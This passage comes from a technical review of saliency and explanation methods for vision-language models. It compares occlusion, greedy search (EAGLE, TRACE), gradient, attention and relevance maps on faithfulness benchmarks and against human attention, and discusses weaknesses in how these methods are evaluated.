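EAGLE had the best scores for all three models, but some of the methods it was compared with were weak. With LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-CAM and iGOS++ each had almost equal insertion and deletion scores, which is about what a random ranking would produce. EAGLE also took about 7 to 20 times as long as the other methods. Its running time of four minutes per caption is acceptable for studying one puzzling caption but too long for a whole benchmark.

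The margins were smaller on MMVP's questions. With LLaVA-1.5, EAGLE scored 0.796 for insertion, against 0.776 for LLaVA-CAM and 0.772 for iGOS++. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller margins to answers that depend heavily on reasoning and language priors. When they counted only the tokens whose score changed by more than 0.2 without the image, EAGLE's lead over LLaVA-CAM grew from 0.020 to 0.079 (0.687 against 0.608). Elsewhere, they criticise this same comparison between the full image and no image.

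They also emphasise that EAGLE needs less memory. It uses 16 gigabytes for LLaVA-1.5 captions, compared with 37 for LLaVA-CAM and 48 for iGOS++. Better engineering of the other two methods may remove most of this advantage. On another benchmark, Gu and colleagues cut LLaVA-CAM from 37.1 to 16.3 gigabytes and iGOS++ from 93.9 to 18.9 by using standard memory-saving settings and smaller images.

### A search that optimises its own test

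EAGLE has a built-in advantage on insertion and deletion. Insertion is the average of $p(S_r)$ along the ranking, and deletion is the average of $p(V \setminus S_r)$. For a single token and regions of equal area, this means

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} F(S_r) = \text{insertion} - \text{deletion} + 1$$

The search therefore tries to maximise insertion minus deletion. Chen and colleagues then compare methods by their insertion and deletion scores, which puts methods with other objectives at a disadvantage.

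Removing one term at a time shows how closely the scores follow the objective. These results are for captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Search objective | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency only | 0.698 | 0.525 |
| Necessity only | 0.618 | 0.461 |
| Both | 0.701 | 0.460 |

Each term mainly improves the score that matches it. With sufficiency alone, EAGLE's deletion score is worse than the 0.507 that iGOS++ achieved.

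Gu and colleagues consider the match a strength, arguing that a search should optimise the ordering that the tests replay. The EAGLE supplement likewise presents the method as a way to find a potential upper bound for explanations of vision-language models. This defence is fair if the goal is to find regions that quickly restore an answer. The insertion curve does measure the model's behaviour, and a method that scores 0.53 when 0.60 is possible has missed a better ordering.

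But a higher score doesn't prove that the ranking better describes how the model used the intact image. At each step, the search keeps the best of up to 64 trials, and a set may score well partly because its outline against the fill forms a recognizable shape. Rescoring every method's ranking with a second fill would show how much of the lead remains.

The pointing game is a more informative test because the search doesn't optimise for it. It counts how often the highest point on a map falls inside the right object. Chen and colleagues made maps for objects named in COCO captions and checked them against hand-drawn boxes. They also tested TAM, which makes maps from the model's internal activations. The table shows the percentage of hits.

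| Model | LLaVA-CAM | TAM | iGOS++ | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 24.7 | 18.2 | 66.2 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 10.5 | 52.9 | 58.2 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.8 | 53.7 | 67.3 | 77.9 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 32.0 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 80.5 |

EAGLE still hit 74 to 78 per cent when the test used exact outlines instead of boxes. These results are better evidence for the search than the insertion scores are, because the search has no access to the boxes or outlines. But the pointing game measures plausibility, as Goldshmidt's test of PixelSHAP does.

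The *PhaseWin* paper also tests image classifiers with μ-fidelity, which measures whether hiding regions with a higher total importance causes a larger fall in the model's score. With CLIP ViT-L/14, greedy search scored 0.174, below the 0.188 of a plain gradient map, although its insertion score was far higher (0.824 against 0.440). With CLIP RN101, the two methods were nearly level on μ-fidelity, at 0.210 and 0.208. The test puts search at some disadvantage, because it depends on the size of each region's importance and a search mainly produces an order. All the correlations were also low. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat insertion as a complete measure of faithfulness.

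None of this evidence comes from an outside group. Hua Zhang is an author of the EAGLE, PhaseWin and TRACE papers.

### Why scores from different papers do not compare

Even results for the same method, model and benchmark can differ widely between papers.

| Method, model and benchmark | Source | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGOS++, LLaVA-1.5-7B, MMVP | Xing and colleagues | 0.811 | 0.366 |
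| | Chen and colleagues | 0.772 | 0.770 |
| Greedy search, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, COCO | Chen and colleagues | 0.701 | 0.460 |
| | *PhaseWin* | 0.628 | 0.435 |
| Greedy search, LLaVA-1.5-7B, RePOPE | Chen and colleagues | 0.700 | 0.265 |
| | Gu and colleagues | 0.768 | 0.160 |

In the first pair, iGOS++ looks excellent in one paper and useless in the other. Xing and colleagues used only questions and tokens that depended on the image, and rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues averaged the unscaled probabilities of all the tokens. If an answer's probability only rises from 0.74 with no image to 0.80 with the whole image, no ranking can produce a large gap between insertion and deletion.

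The scale probably isn't the whole explanation, since iGOS++ also had nearly equal scores (0.583 and 0.578) in Chen and colleagues' results for image-dependent tokens. A map may lose detail when the test converts it into a ranking of 64 regions. Different samples, prompts, image sizes and fills can also change the numbers. Comparisons are safest between methods in the same table, though even there, a method's inventors usually know the best settings for their own method better than those for its rivals.

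### Searching for a set of fixed size

A researcher who wants only ten useful regions doesn't need to rank all 64. Gu and colleagues' TRACE method searches directly for a set of a chosen size, which may help in cases like the three-part graph, where greedy search gets stuck.

1. Draw 32 random masks, each leaving exactly 10 of the 64 regions visible.
2. Run the model on each and record the probability of the target answer.
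3. Take the seven best masks and make the regions in them more likely to appear in the next draw.
4. Repeat for five rounds in total and return the best mask found.

This search tests at most 160 of about 150 billion possible masks. Gu and colleagues do not claim that it finds the best possible set. TRACE scores only sufficiency, so each mask takes one pass.

The same paper also proposes CoPAIR, which merges the 64 regions into about 16 larger groups, tests each group, and then tests pairs of the most promising ones. This can find two regions that matter only together, but the groups often include irrelevant background. TRACE and CoPAIR can also each provide a starting point for a full greedy ranking, though the benefit on vision-language models is small. For example, on POPE with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, starting from TRACE raised the insertion score from 0.931 to 0.935.

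The small sets aren't very stable and depend partly on the chosen size. In a test with CLIP on 100 photographs, the top four regions of a six-region mask included, on average, only 43 per cent of the regions that TRACE chose when it looked for four. Random choice would give about 6 per cent, so the search isn't choosing regions arbitrarily. But several different sets can apparently support the same answer, so it would be misleading to call any one of them *the* evidence the model used.

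### Hiding regions to correct a wrong answer

Chen and colleagues also used EAGLE to study object hallucination, in which a model reports an object that isn't in the image. They took RePOPE questions that a model had answered incorrectly, including some where it had denied an object that was present. They ranked the regions by their effect on the correct answer, then removed those that worked against that answer until the model's written answer changed.

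With LLaVA-1.5, EAGLE had to remove an average of 8.4 per cent of the regions, about five out of 64, to correct an error. The best competing method, iGOS++, had to remove 47.7 per cent. When limited to removing a tenth of the regions, EAGLE corrected 77.5 per cent of the errors and iGOS++ corrected 37.5 per cent. Within the same limit, EAGLE corrected between 74 and 80 per cent of the errors across the other three models.

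Some of the examples are convincing. LLaVA-1.5 wrongly reported a snowboard in a photograph, and EAGLE traced the error to a surfboard. When a fork partly hid a spoon on a plate, InternVL3.5 answered that there was no spoon, but it answered correctly once the head of the fork was removed.

Gu and colleagues tested single masks on the same benchmark. TRACE's masks corrected 94.44 per cent of wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B (255 of 270) and 96.00 per cent from LLaVA-1.5-7B (288 of 300). CoPAIR's masks corrected 84.4 and 82.7 per cent, respectively. These masks appear to keep ten regions and hide the other 54, which changes the image far more than removing five.

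TRACE's procedure makes high success rates likely. It requires the correct answer in advance, tries up to 160 masks, and keeps the one that gives this answer the highest probability. It then counts a success if the model gives the correct answer with that mask. The repair rate is therefore close to the share of errors for which at least one of the masks happened to work.

The other methods show that even a nearly uninformative ranking can correct most of these errors if the researcher can try enough lengths of it. When Gu and colleagues tried every length, greedy search corrected more than 99 per cent of the errors on both models, though it took over 4,000 passes per question compared with TRACE's 165. LLaVA-CAM corrected about 70 per cent in the same way, even though its scores on these questions with Qwen2.5-VL-3B were 0.375 for insertion and 0.392 for deletion, no better than we would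 expect from a random order.

A yes-or-no question also leaves the model only one other answer to switch to. If the model wrongly reports a snowboard, hiding 54 of 64 regions may make it answer "no" because there is hardly anything left to see. A correction of that kind doesn't identify what the model had mistaken for a snowboard. Gu and colleagues do not report how often showing ten random regions or a blank image would correct the answers. These two controls would take little compute and make the results much easier to interpret. A third control would use the same mask with a question about an object that is visible in the remaining regions, to check that the model hasn't started answering "no" to everything.

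Removing a few regions is stronger evidence, because most of the scene remains. It shows that the answer depended on something in those regions, at least with that fill. Chen and colleagues say their method explains hallucinations and partly corrects them but does not prevent them. They assume that someone has already identified the error.

The effect of removing even a small region can have more than one explanation. The fork may have distracted InternVL3.5 from the spoon, as Chen and colleagues suggest. But covering the head of a fork leaves a handle that could belong to a spoon, so the model may have said "yes" because the edited fork looked like a spoon. Covering the head of a fork in a photograph with no spoon and asking the same question would help distinguish these explanations.

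## Gradient and attention maps compared with occlusion

Occlusion and greedy search take hundreds or thousands of forward passes. Several gradient and attention methods need only one or two, because they calculate a map from the model's internal values without altering the image. These methods all require downloadable weights, whereas occlusion also works through a service that returns log-probabilities. Each also measures something other than the effect of hiding a region, and that measurement is sometimes a poor substitute for the effect itself.

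### Gradients, Grad-CAM and LLaVA-CAM

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in a pixel, which can be very different from the effect of hiding it. Suppose that in the titration question B's logit is 3.0 when the steep part of the curve is invisible, reaches 4.0 when the ink is half as dark as in the original, and stays there as the ink gets darker. Lightening the original ink a little doesn't change the logit, so the gradient is zero and the gradient map is blank there. Covering the steep part lowers the logit by 1.0 and the log-probability by 0.266, so the occlusion map is red there.

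Plain gradients also fluctuate from layer to layer in deep networks, which gives speckled maps, as Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, notes. Grad-CAM makes smoother maps from features, the numbers that a chosen layer computes for each part of the image. If $h_{i,k}$ is feature $k$ of visual token $i$, $n$ is the number of visual tokens and $z$ is the answer's logit, the map is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial z}{\partial h_{i,k}}, \qquad G_i = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k h_{i,k}\Big)$$

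A token is bright if it contains features that help the answer on average across the image. This averaging can lose information. For example, if a dark line supports answer B on the curve but counts against it on the axis, the two effects may cancel. Setting negative values to zero also removes all regions that count against the answer. Each map takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

*MCA-LLaVA* (2025) describes LLaVA-CAM as a combination of Grad-CAM and the attention map. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) tested LLaVA-CAM in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*. They took the gradients from the seventh layer because the method's inventors had warned that information becomes diluted in the deepest layers.

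Gradient-based maps need few passes but a lot of memory, because the software must keep intermediate results for the backward pass. To avoid running out of memory on 48-gigabyte graphics cards, Ky and colleagues limited Qwen2.5-VL to images of 313,600 pixels. An average local chemistry image has about 777,000 pixels. Fitting this limit would remove about three fifths of them, so the map would explain the model's answer to an exam question with a less detailed image.

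### Attention and rollout

Raw attention maps need only a forward pass. *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs* (Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha, 2026) makes them for questions about charts. It sums the attention from each answer token to the visual tokens over all layers and attention heads (the parallel attention calculations within a layer), then overlays the totals on the image. Some software discards the attention weights to save time, and Ky and colleagues had to modify Qwen2.5-VL's code to keep them.

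An attention weight doesn't measure the content that one position receives from another. Suppose a token from the blank margin has a weight of 0.30 and carries information that would add 0.1 to B's logit at a weight of 1. A token from the curve has a weight of 0.05, but its information would add 8. The margin token then contributes 0.03 and the curve token 0.40, yet the raw attention map shows the margin six times as bright as the curve.

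Attention rollout also follows indirect routes, for example from the image to a word in the question and from there to the answer. It multiplies the attention matrices $A^{(l)}$ of all $L$ layers, after averaging each with the identity matrix $\mathbf{I}$ to allow for the information that a position carries forward unchanged:

$$R = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)} \hat A^{(1)}, \qquad \hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac12\big(A^{(l)} + \mathbf{I}\big)$$

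Like raw attention, attention rollout takes one forward pass and ignores the content of the tokens. Multiplying the attention matrices across layers also amplifies noise in deep networks.

Neither map depends on which answer the researcher wants to explain. The attention weights at the position where the model writes its answer letter are the same whether the researcher asks why it chose B or why it didn't choose A. Occlusion gives a separate map for every option from the same set of forward passes.

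### Relevance propagation and TAM

Chefer and colleagues made the map specific to an answer in 2021. As Shen describes their method, it multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero, and averages over the heads to get a matrix $E$ for each layer. Relevance then accumulates from layer to layer:

$$R \leftarrow R + E R$$

This needs gradients as well as attention weights, so it takes a backward pass.

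Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the answer's logit and divides it among the inputs, one layer at a time. If a unit outputs 4 because one input added 5 and another subtracted 1, the inputs receive credits of 5 and −1, which still add up to 4. AttnLRP extends these rules to attention layers. Because the method divides the existing score, a region's credit may not match the drop in score when that region is hidden. For example, both "hydrogen" labels on the beaker can receive credit although hiding either one alone has no effect. AttnLRP also keeps negative credits, unlike Grad-CAM.

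AttnLRP needs only about one backward pass to compute, but it takes a good deal of programming to implement. Ky and colleagues had to replace parts of each model's attention, normalisation and activation code. They also left out a rule that AttnLRP's inventors recommend for reducing noise in the vision encoder, because it produced invalid numbers. Their results may therefore understate how well the full method works.

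TAM deals with a problem in written answers, where the map for one word often still highlights regions that belong to earlier words. It first scores each visual token by how strongly its features activate the current word. According to *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (2025), it then estimates the interference from earlier words in the prompt and the answer, weighting each by its relevance to the current word, and subtracts that interference from the map. The estimate leaves out earlier copies of the same word. Finally, a filter removes isolated specks.

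TAM needs the model's internal activations but no gradients. It measures how strongly each part of the image is associated with a word, so it suits a word for something pictured, such as "dog", better than an answer choice such as "B". On an exam question, it might highlight the printed letter B instead of the curve that made B the right answer.

### The Saliency-R1 comparison

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, compared most of these methods with one of their own. Theirs corrects the weakness of raw attention in the example of the margin and the curve. For visual token $p$, it adds up

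$$c_p = \sum_{l,h} \alpha_{l,h,p}\, v_{l,h,p}$$

Here $\alpha_{l,h,p}$ is the attention weight that head $h$ of layer $l$ assigns to the token, and $v_{l,h,p}$ is how much the token's information would add to the answer's logit at full attention. Negative totals become zero. The forward pass provides every term in the formula.

They tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 1,000 images from each of three datasets: COCO captions, OpenPSG and GranDf. They removed the highest-ranked 5, 15 and 30 per cent of pixels, or restored them to a blank canvas, and recorded the mean log-likelihood of the model's original response, scaled so that the full image scores 100 and a blank one scores 0. Each cell below gives the results for the three percentages in that order.

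| Pixels removed (lower is better) | COCO | OpenPSG | GranDf |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM and Grad-CAM | 86.2 / 82.4 / 78.3 | 87.3 / 82.5 / 76.6 | 81.7 / 78.2 / 74.1 |
| Raw attention | 84.4 / 78.9 / 73.5 | 85.1 / 77.4 / 68.7 | 79.7 / 73.0 / 66.6 |
| Attention rollout | 84.8 / 71.6 / 58.5 | 87.8 / 73.6 / 59.3 | 83.6 / 70.2 / 58.9 |
| AttnLRP | 76.4 / 64.2 / 52.9 | 84.6 / 71.5 / 58.5 | 71.0 / 57.1 / 44.6 |
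| TAM | 83.9 / 79.3 / 73.3 | 82.9 / 77.0 / 69.8 | 78.4 / 73.5 / 66.9 |
| Saliency-R1 map | 71.0 / 59.5 / 50.3 | 71.5 / 59.3 / 49.1 | 68.9 / 57.0 / 49.2 |

| Pixels restored (higher is better) | COCO | OpenPSG | GranDf |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM and Grad-CAM | −0.1 / 2.5 / 28.0 | −7.1 / −2.3 / 16.1 | −4.8 / 3.9 / 23.0 |
| Raw attention | −0.1 / −0.1 / 16.0 | −7.1 / −6.5 / 10.6 | −5.6 / −2.1 / 15.9 |
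| Attention rollout | −0.1 / 0.0 / 38.4 | −8.4 / −2.8 / 24.4 | −4.9 / 1.4 / 26.0 |
| AttnLRP | −0.1 / 12.1 / 45.7 | −11.8 / 3.9 / 39.7 | −13.5 / −1.6 / 30.4 |
| TAM | 0.0 / 23.5 / 45.2 | −3.7 / 8.4 / 30.9 | 4.0 / 14.9 / 36.9 |
| Saliency-R1 map | 0.1 / 14.4 / 45.2 | −2.7 / 9.2 / 35.9 | −0.6 / 11.8 / 36.6 |

The Saliency-R1 map is best in eight of the nine removal results but only three of the nine restoration results, where TAM or AttnLRP usually does best. Raw attention is weak throughout. CAM, the method from which Grad-CAM developed, has the same scores as Grad-CAM everywhere, so the six baselines give only five distinct sets of scores.

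TAM scores well on tests that restore pixels and poorly on tests that remove them, possibly because its filter leaves compact patches that a model can recognise on a blank canvas. Removing scattered pixels damages the picture in many places, so a speckled map could get a good removal score partly through general damage. A random pixel ranking would show how much of the score comes from damage alone, but the tables don't include one. They also leave out sliding-square occlusion, so we can't tell from them whether any of these maps is better or worse than occlusion.

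The negative scores show how odd the test images are. On GranDf, restoring only the 5 per cent of the image that AttnLRP ranked highest made the response less likely than it was with no image.

### A different benchmark, a different ranking

Ky and colleagues got a very different ranking on RePOPE's yes-or-no questions about objects. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, using heavy blur as the fill, and chance is about zero.

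| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InternVL, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.002 | 0.003 | −0.004 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.002 | −0.108 | −0.044 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.007 | −0.133 | −0.062 |
| TAM | 0.002 | −0.076 | −0.033 |
| AttnLRP | −0.001 | 0.013 | 0.033 |
| Attention rollout | 0.002 | 0.141 | 0.211 |
| Chefer and colleagues | −0.003 | 0.110 | 0.018 |

On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model in Gong and colleagues' tables, no method does noticeably better than chance. On LLaVA-1.5, a random order beats LLaVA-CAM. The EAGLE paper also reports that EAGLE did much better than LLaVA-CAM. Rollout does best on two of the models here, though AttnLRP beat it in nearly all of Gong and colleagues' results.

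Ky and colleagues argue that scores like these are misleading because a perfect map gets the same score as a random one when the model can answer from the text. They propose a score for how much the image and the question matter together. At each step of the deletion test, it is

$$p(\text{both hidden}) - p(\text{image part hidden}) - p(\text{words hidden}) + p(\text{nothing hidden})$$

A similar calculation gives the insertion score, and the final score averages the two. AttnLRP scored 0.102, rollout 0.101, and TAM and LLaVA-CAM 0.081 each. A random map scored 0.073, only 0.029 below AttnLRP.

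The score also handles redundancy poorly, although it is meant to account for it. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.95 with everything visible and 0.50 with both the relevant image part and the relevant words hidden. If the model needs both, hiding either one lowers the probability to 0.50, and the score is 0.45. If either one is enough, hiding one leaves the probability at 0.95, and the score is −0.45. A map that picked out irrelevant patches and words would score 0, so in this case the correct map scores lower than a useless one. The score is useful for checking whether an answer combines image and text, but it isn't a general measure of faithfulness.

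### Randomised parameters and hidden words

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compared saliency maps with an edge detector and also introduced a test that needs no fill. Adebayo and colleagues replaced an image classifier's learned parameters with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back. If a map explains what the network learned, it should change when those parameters are replaced. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, produced much the same maps even with the higher layers randomised.

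Raw attention and rollout would fail part of this test because the model computes attention weights before it reaches the output layer. If a researcher randomised only that layer and kept the text fixed, the weights would stay the same, but the answer's score, which an occlusion map uses, would change completely. Passing is only a minimum requirement. LLaVA-CAM builds on a method that passes, but it did worse than chance on LLaVA-1.5.

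Another approach is to build images in which the right location is known. Zimmermann and Boussard (2025), in *Needle in a Patched Haystack*, divided images into a grid, put a word in one patch and left the others blank or filled them with another word or dummy text. They tested similarity maps from ColPali and ColQwen, which search collections of document pages, and from Gemma-3-4B. These maps colour each patch by how close its internal representation is to that of a word in the query. They can look just like gradient or attention maps, but they are neither.

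In the simplest version, one patch was black and the rest were white. ColPali's map never ranked the black patch first at any position in the grid, but often ranked it near the top. A ring of patches near the bottom left behaved differently from the others, and Zimmermann and Boussard traced this to a fault in the model's image representations. ColQwen's results also varied by position, with a gradient towards the bottom left. The maps improved as the images became more like real documents, which both models were trained on.

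A document search model can't fairly be expected to find a black square with no text, but the position effects are harder to excuse. Similarity also isn't directly connected to the model's output, so a patch can resemble the word "hydrogen" without affecting the answer. An easy way to check any saliency method, including occlusion, is to move one detail around an otherwise identical image, since the bright spot should move with it.

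### Sharp attention and correct answers

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation between the shape of an attention map and whether the answer was correct, although people often trust an answer more when the map has one neat spot on the right object. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. On 3,090 examples, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for how spread out the attention was (95 per cent confidence interval −0.047 to 0.024) and 0.001 for the number of separate bright areas.

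In one example, PaliGemma's attention was tightly concentrated when it incorrectly answered that a dog was not wearing a collar.

The models do contain information about whether their answers are correct. A simple classifier trained on LLaVA-1.5's hidden states separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.956, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier with access to attention from all 32 layers reached 0.725, so attention contains some of this information, but not in a form that anyone could see in a heatmap.

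This is strong evidence against using sharp attention as a sign of reliability. It is weaker evidence against attention maps as explanations, because a faithful map of a wrong answer should show what led to the error. Mann and colleagues also masked the 30 per cent of patches with the most attention, which lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 on PaliGemma. Some of those patches clearly mattered, but masking any 30 per cent of an image does some harm, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret without the result for random patches.

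### Separating specific effects from general damage

In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (October 2026), Kadir and Sonntag studied sets of 100 attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, each about 9 per cent of the model's total. To find one such set, they gave the model requests such as "Find the truck." and selected the heads that attended most strongly from the words of the request to the truck. They then blocked those heads from attending to the image while the model answered 400 four-option questions about what a photograph showed.

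Each question came with a matched photograph, which showed the correct option, and a mismatched one, which showed none of the options. Subtracting the drop in the correct letter's probability on mismatched images from the drop on matched ones was meant to cancel any general damage, but it couldn't because the probability on mismatched images was already 0.217, about chance, and could not fall much further. Kadir and Sonntag noticed this and added sets of heads chosen to cause general damage.

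| Heads blocked from the image | Drop, matched | Drop, mismatched | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 found from the words of the request | 0.112 | −0.013 | 0.125 |
| 100 that attend most to the first token | 0.002 | −0.005 | 0.007 |
| 96 heads, making up three whole layers | 0.005 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| 400 random heads | 0.010 | −0.015 | 0.025 |

Blocking four times as many heads at random had much less effect, so the damage is specific to the chosen heads. Blocking them also did more damage than blocking any of 250 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

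Another control used questions that the model could answer from the text. Blocking the chosen heads from the image left those answers unchanged, while blocking the same heads from the text lowered the correct letter's probability by 0.645. The drop shows that disrupting these heads can affect answers to the control questions.

The cleanest comparison used grids of four photographs. Kadir and Sonntag hid either the photograph with the answer or one of the other three from the chosen heads. Both changes remove an equal area, so comparing them within each question cancels out the general damage from hiding a photograph. The correct letter's probability differed by 0.333 between the two, compared with a maximum of 0.716 from greying out the photograph itself. For random sets of heads, the difference averaged almost exactly zero.

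Blocking the 100 heads with the most attention to images had no measurable effect (a difference of −0.002), yet a map that sums attention over all heads gives these heads the most weight. This is evidence against raw attention maps, but it doesn't prove that the heads do nothing. The model may have used other heads instead, just as it could use the second label on the beaker.

The other concerns position. Blocking the chosen heads only at the final position, where the model writes its letter, also had no effect. Blocking them at the question and options gave a difference of 0.140. In these heads, information from the image reached the answer through the words of the question, and a map of attention from the final position would miss that route. Gong and colleagues leave out indirect routes because they consider them minor, but these results and those for VTRACE make that doubtful.

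The same controls would improve most tests of saliency maps. A researcher can cover a map's ten highest-ranked patches and compare the drop with those from many random sets of ten. If $b$ of $R$ random sets cause at least as large a drop, the p-value is $(b+1)/(R+1)$, so the lowest possible value with 20 sets is 0.048. One random set is far too few, because results can vary widely between sets. When Kadir and Sonntag forced heads to attend to a particular photograph, single random sets of heads scored from −0.34 to 0.84, and none of the sets they had selected stood out.

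### When each method is the better choice

Speed is the best argument for the internal methods. Gong and colleagues needed 2.3 seconds per map for CAM, 2.6 for their own method, 3.9 for rollout, 4.5 for AttnLRP and 5.6 for TAM, including the time to generate the response. They used their maps as a training signal, rewarding the model when more of the map fell inside a human-drawn box around the relevant region. Three rounds of training on 8,080 questions, with eight responses to each, require about 194,000 maps. Occlusion, at 904 passes per map, would have needed about 175 million passes.

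Long answers widen the gap in computation if the researcher wants to allow for changes in the text. Shen's GLIMPSE, which combines gradients and attention, explains a whole response with one forward pass and one backward pass per generated token. A 200-token answer takes 200 backward passes, while regenerating it under each of 903 squares takes about 180,000 forward passes. However, GLIMPSE keeps the text fixed, so it doesn't measure how the answer would change if part of the image were hidden.

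The internal methods can also show finer detail. Gradients give a value for every pixel, and attention maps give one for every visual token. In Qwen2.5-VL, a token covers a quarter of the area of the black square used in the chemistry study. Maps of visual tokens are less precise than they look, though, because each token can contain information from elsewhere in the image.

Most gradient and attention methods also run the model on the original image alone, so they don't add a black square that could look like part of a bar. This is an advantage for charts where every plausible fill has a meaning. AttnLRP is a sensible choice for these charts if its code works with the model, because it is specific to the answer and keeps negative values.

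For screening thousands of images, the Saliency-R1 map or AttnLRP seems preferable to raw attention, but the RePOPE results are a good reason to compare them with random rankings on a few dozen examples first. Rollout is worth including in that comparison because it takes little extra work and came out ahead on two of the three models tested on RePOPE. TAM suits captions and other answers that name visible things.

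Occlusion is better when the claim is that an answer depended on a region, when the difference between two answer options matters, or when the model's weights are unavailable. It is also easier to check, because each value comes from two runs that anyone with the same model can repeat.

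## Occlusion maps compared with human judgement

After making occlusion maps for an early question-answering model, Goyal and colleagues checked whether the maps matched the parts of the image that people consider useful. The human maps came from *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016), in which online workers saw a blurred photograph, a question and the correct answer. The workers sharpened just enough of the photograph for someone else to answer the question.

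Goyal and colleagues shrank both kinds of map to 14 by 14 cells, ignored whether each change was positive or negative, and ranked the cells by importance. The table gives each ranking's average correlation with the human ranking. The occlusion and guided backpropagation results cover 1,374 question-image pairs, and the rows for the central spot and general saliency come from Das and colleagues.

| Compared with a human map | Rank correlation |
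|---|---|
| Random map | 0.000 |
| Occlusion | 0.173 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.292 |
| The same central spot on every image | 0.458 |
| Saliency model that ignores the question | 0.497 |
| Another person's map | 0.623 |

People tend to ask about things near the centre of an image, so a bright spot in the middle of every image matches human maps far better than occlusion maps do, although it contains no information about the model or the question. When Das and colleagues kept only the human maps that did not correlate positively with this spot, the saliency model's correlation with human maps fell to −0.063, and that of the models' best attention maps fell from 0.264 to 0.114. Goyal and colleagues did not repeat this test for occlusion, so some of its 0.173 correlation may also come from people's preference for the centre.

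The study's more useful result didn't require human maps. Covering a cell often changed the model's answer, and the number of changes correctly predicted whether the original answer was right 72 per cent of the time. The study doesn't report how accurate a simpler rule would be. If the model answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly, for example, always predicting that it was right would be accurate 60 per cent of the time. Still, anyone who makes an occlusion map can count the changed answers without running the model again.

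### Why a map may disagree with people

Some of the disagreement comes from the method. One cell of a 16 by 16 grid hides only 0.4 per cent of the image, and a model can probably still recognise a parrot with that cell hidden. The tasks also differ, because the workers marked regions that were enough for an answer, while occlusion tests whether the model can still answer without each cell. On the beaker with two "hydrogen" labels, a worker would correctly sharpen one label and occlusion would correctly leave both blank.

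Shen compared several kinds of saliency map for Qwen2.5-VL-32B with the same set of human maps. The correlation ranged from −0.153 for one version of Chefer and colleagues' method to 0.250 for GLIMPSE. Removing the setting that gives later layers more weight lowered GLIMPSE's score to −0.167. The model was the same throughout, so these differences come from the maps. Shen therefore disputes an earlier conclusion, based on an iGOS++ score of −0.20, that vision-language models attend to very different parts of an image than people do.

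The human maps also did better than every automatic map in Shen's deletion and insertion tests. Over the top 30 per cent of patches, they scored 0.589 for deletion and 0.502 for insertion, compared with 0.617 and 0.424 for GLIMPSE. So the model apparently depended on much of what people marked, and the automatic maps missed some of it. Part of the advantage may come from shape, because each human map averages at least three people's markings and probably restores whole objects instead of scattered patches.

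In other cases, the model may really use different evidence from people. When Shen asked what type of tennis court a photograph showed, the human map centred on the player, while GLIMPSE highlighted the orange surface and the lines. The model correctly answered clay. The surface is better evidence than the player, so a low agreement score here is no reason to distrust the map or the answer. Agreement with people measures a map's plausibility, not its faithfulness to the model. Xing and colleagues also found that plausible regions sometimes accompanied wrong answers.

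A low score can also reflect how a study measures human attention. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, tracked the eyes of 49 people looking at 200 photographs. The average correlation between two people's eye movements was only 0.248 when they described the whole scene, and 0.272 when they described what someone in it was paying attention to. Occlusion's score of 0.173 is 28 per cent of the agreement between people in the sharpening task, but about two thirds of the agreement between people's eye movements. The second comparison isn't a real score for occlusion, because the images and tasks differ.

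### Removing objects for people and models

A fairer test changes the image for people as well as for the model. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (Wen, Madinei and Eckstein, 2026) did this with 307 photographs of everyday scenes. GPT-4o listed the objects, the segmentation model SAM 3 outlined them, and Nano Banana 2 removed one object at a time and filled the gap. After people checked the edits, 1,306 edited photographs remained, three to six for each scene.

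The team asked 227 people and 19 models for a one-sentence guess at what was happening. No person saw two versions of the same scene. For each object $o$, the importance score is

$$\text{importance}(o) = 1 - \text{average of } \cos(d, d'_o)$$

Here $d$ is the embedding of a description of the original photograph, and $d'_o$ is the embedding of a description of the photograph without the object. The cosine measures how similar the two embeddings are, and the average runs over all pairs of descriptions. An object scores high if people or models describe the scene differently without it.

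The models and a group of five people chose the same object as most important in 57 to 65 per cent of scenes. A second group of five people agreed with the first in 73 per cent, and random choice would agree in about 25 per cent. When ranking all the objects, the models also agreed with people less than the two groups agreed with each other, with a Kendall correlation (a measure of agreement between two rankings) of 0.37 to 0.51, compared with 0.58.

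The gap depends on how much people agree. Wen and colleagues measured agreement in each scene by how often a single description led to the same most important object as all the descriptions combined, then divided the scenes into quarters by this measure.

| Human agreement | Average model match (%) | Match between groups of people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 33.8 | 28.6 |
| Second quarter | 50.6 | 64.9 |
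| Third quarter | 73.5 | 98.7 |
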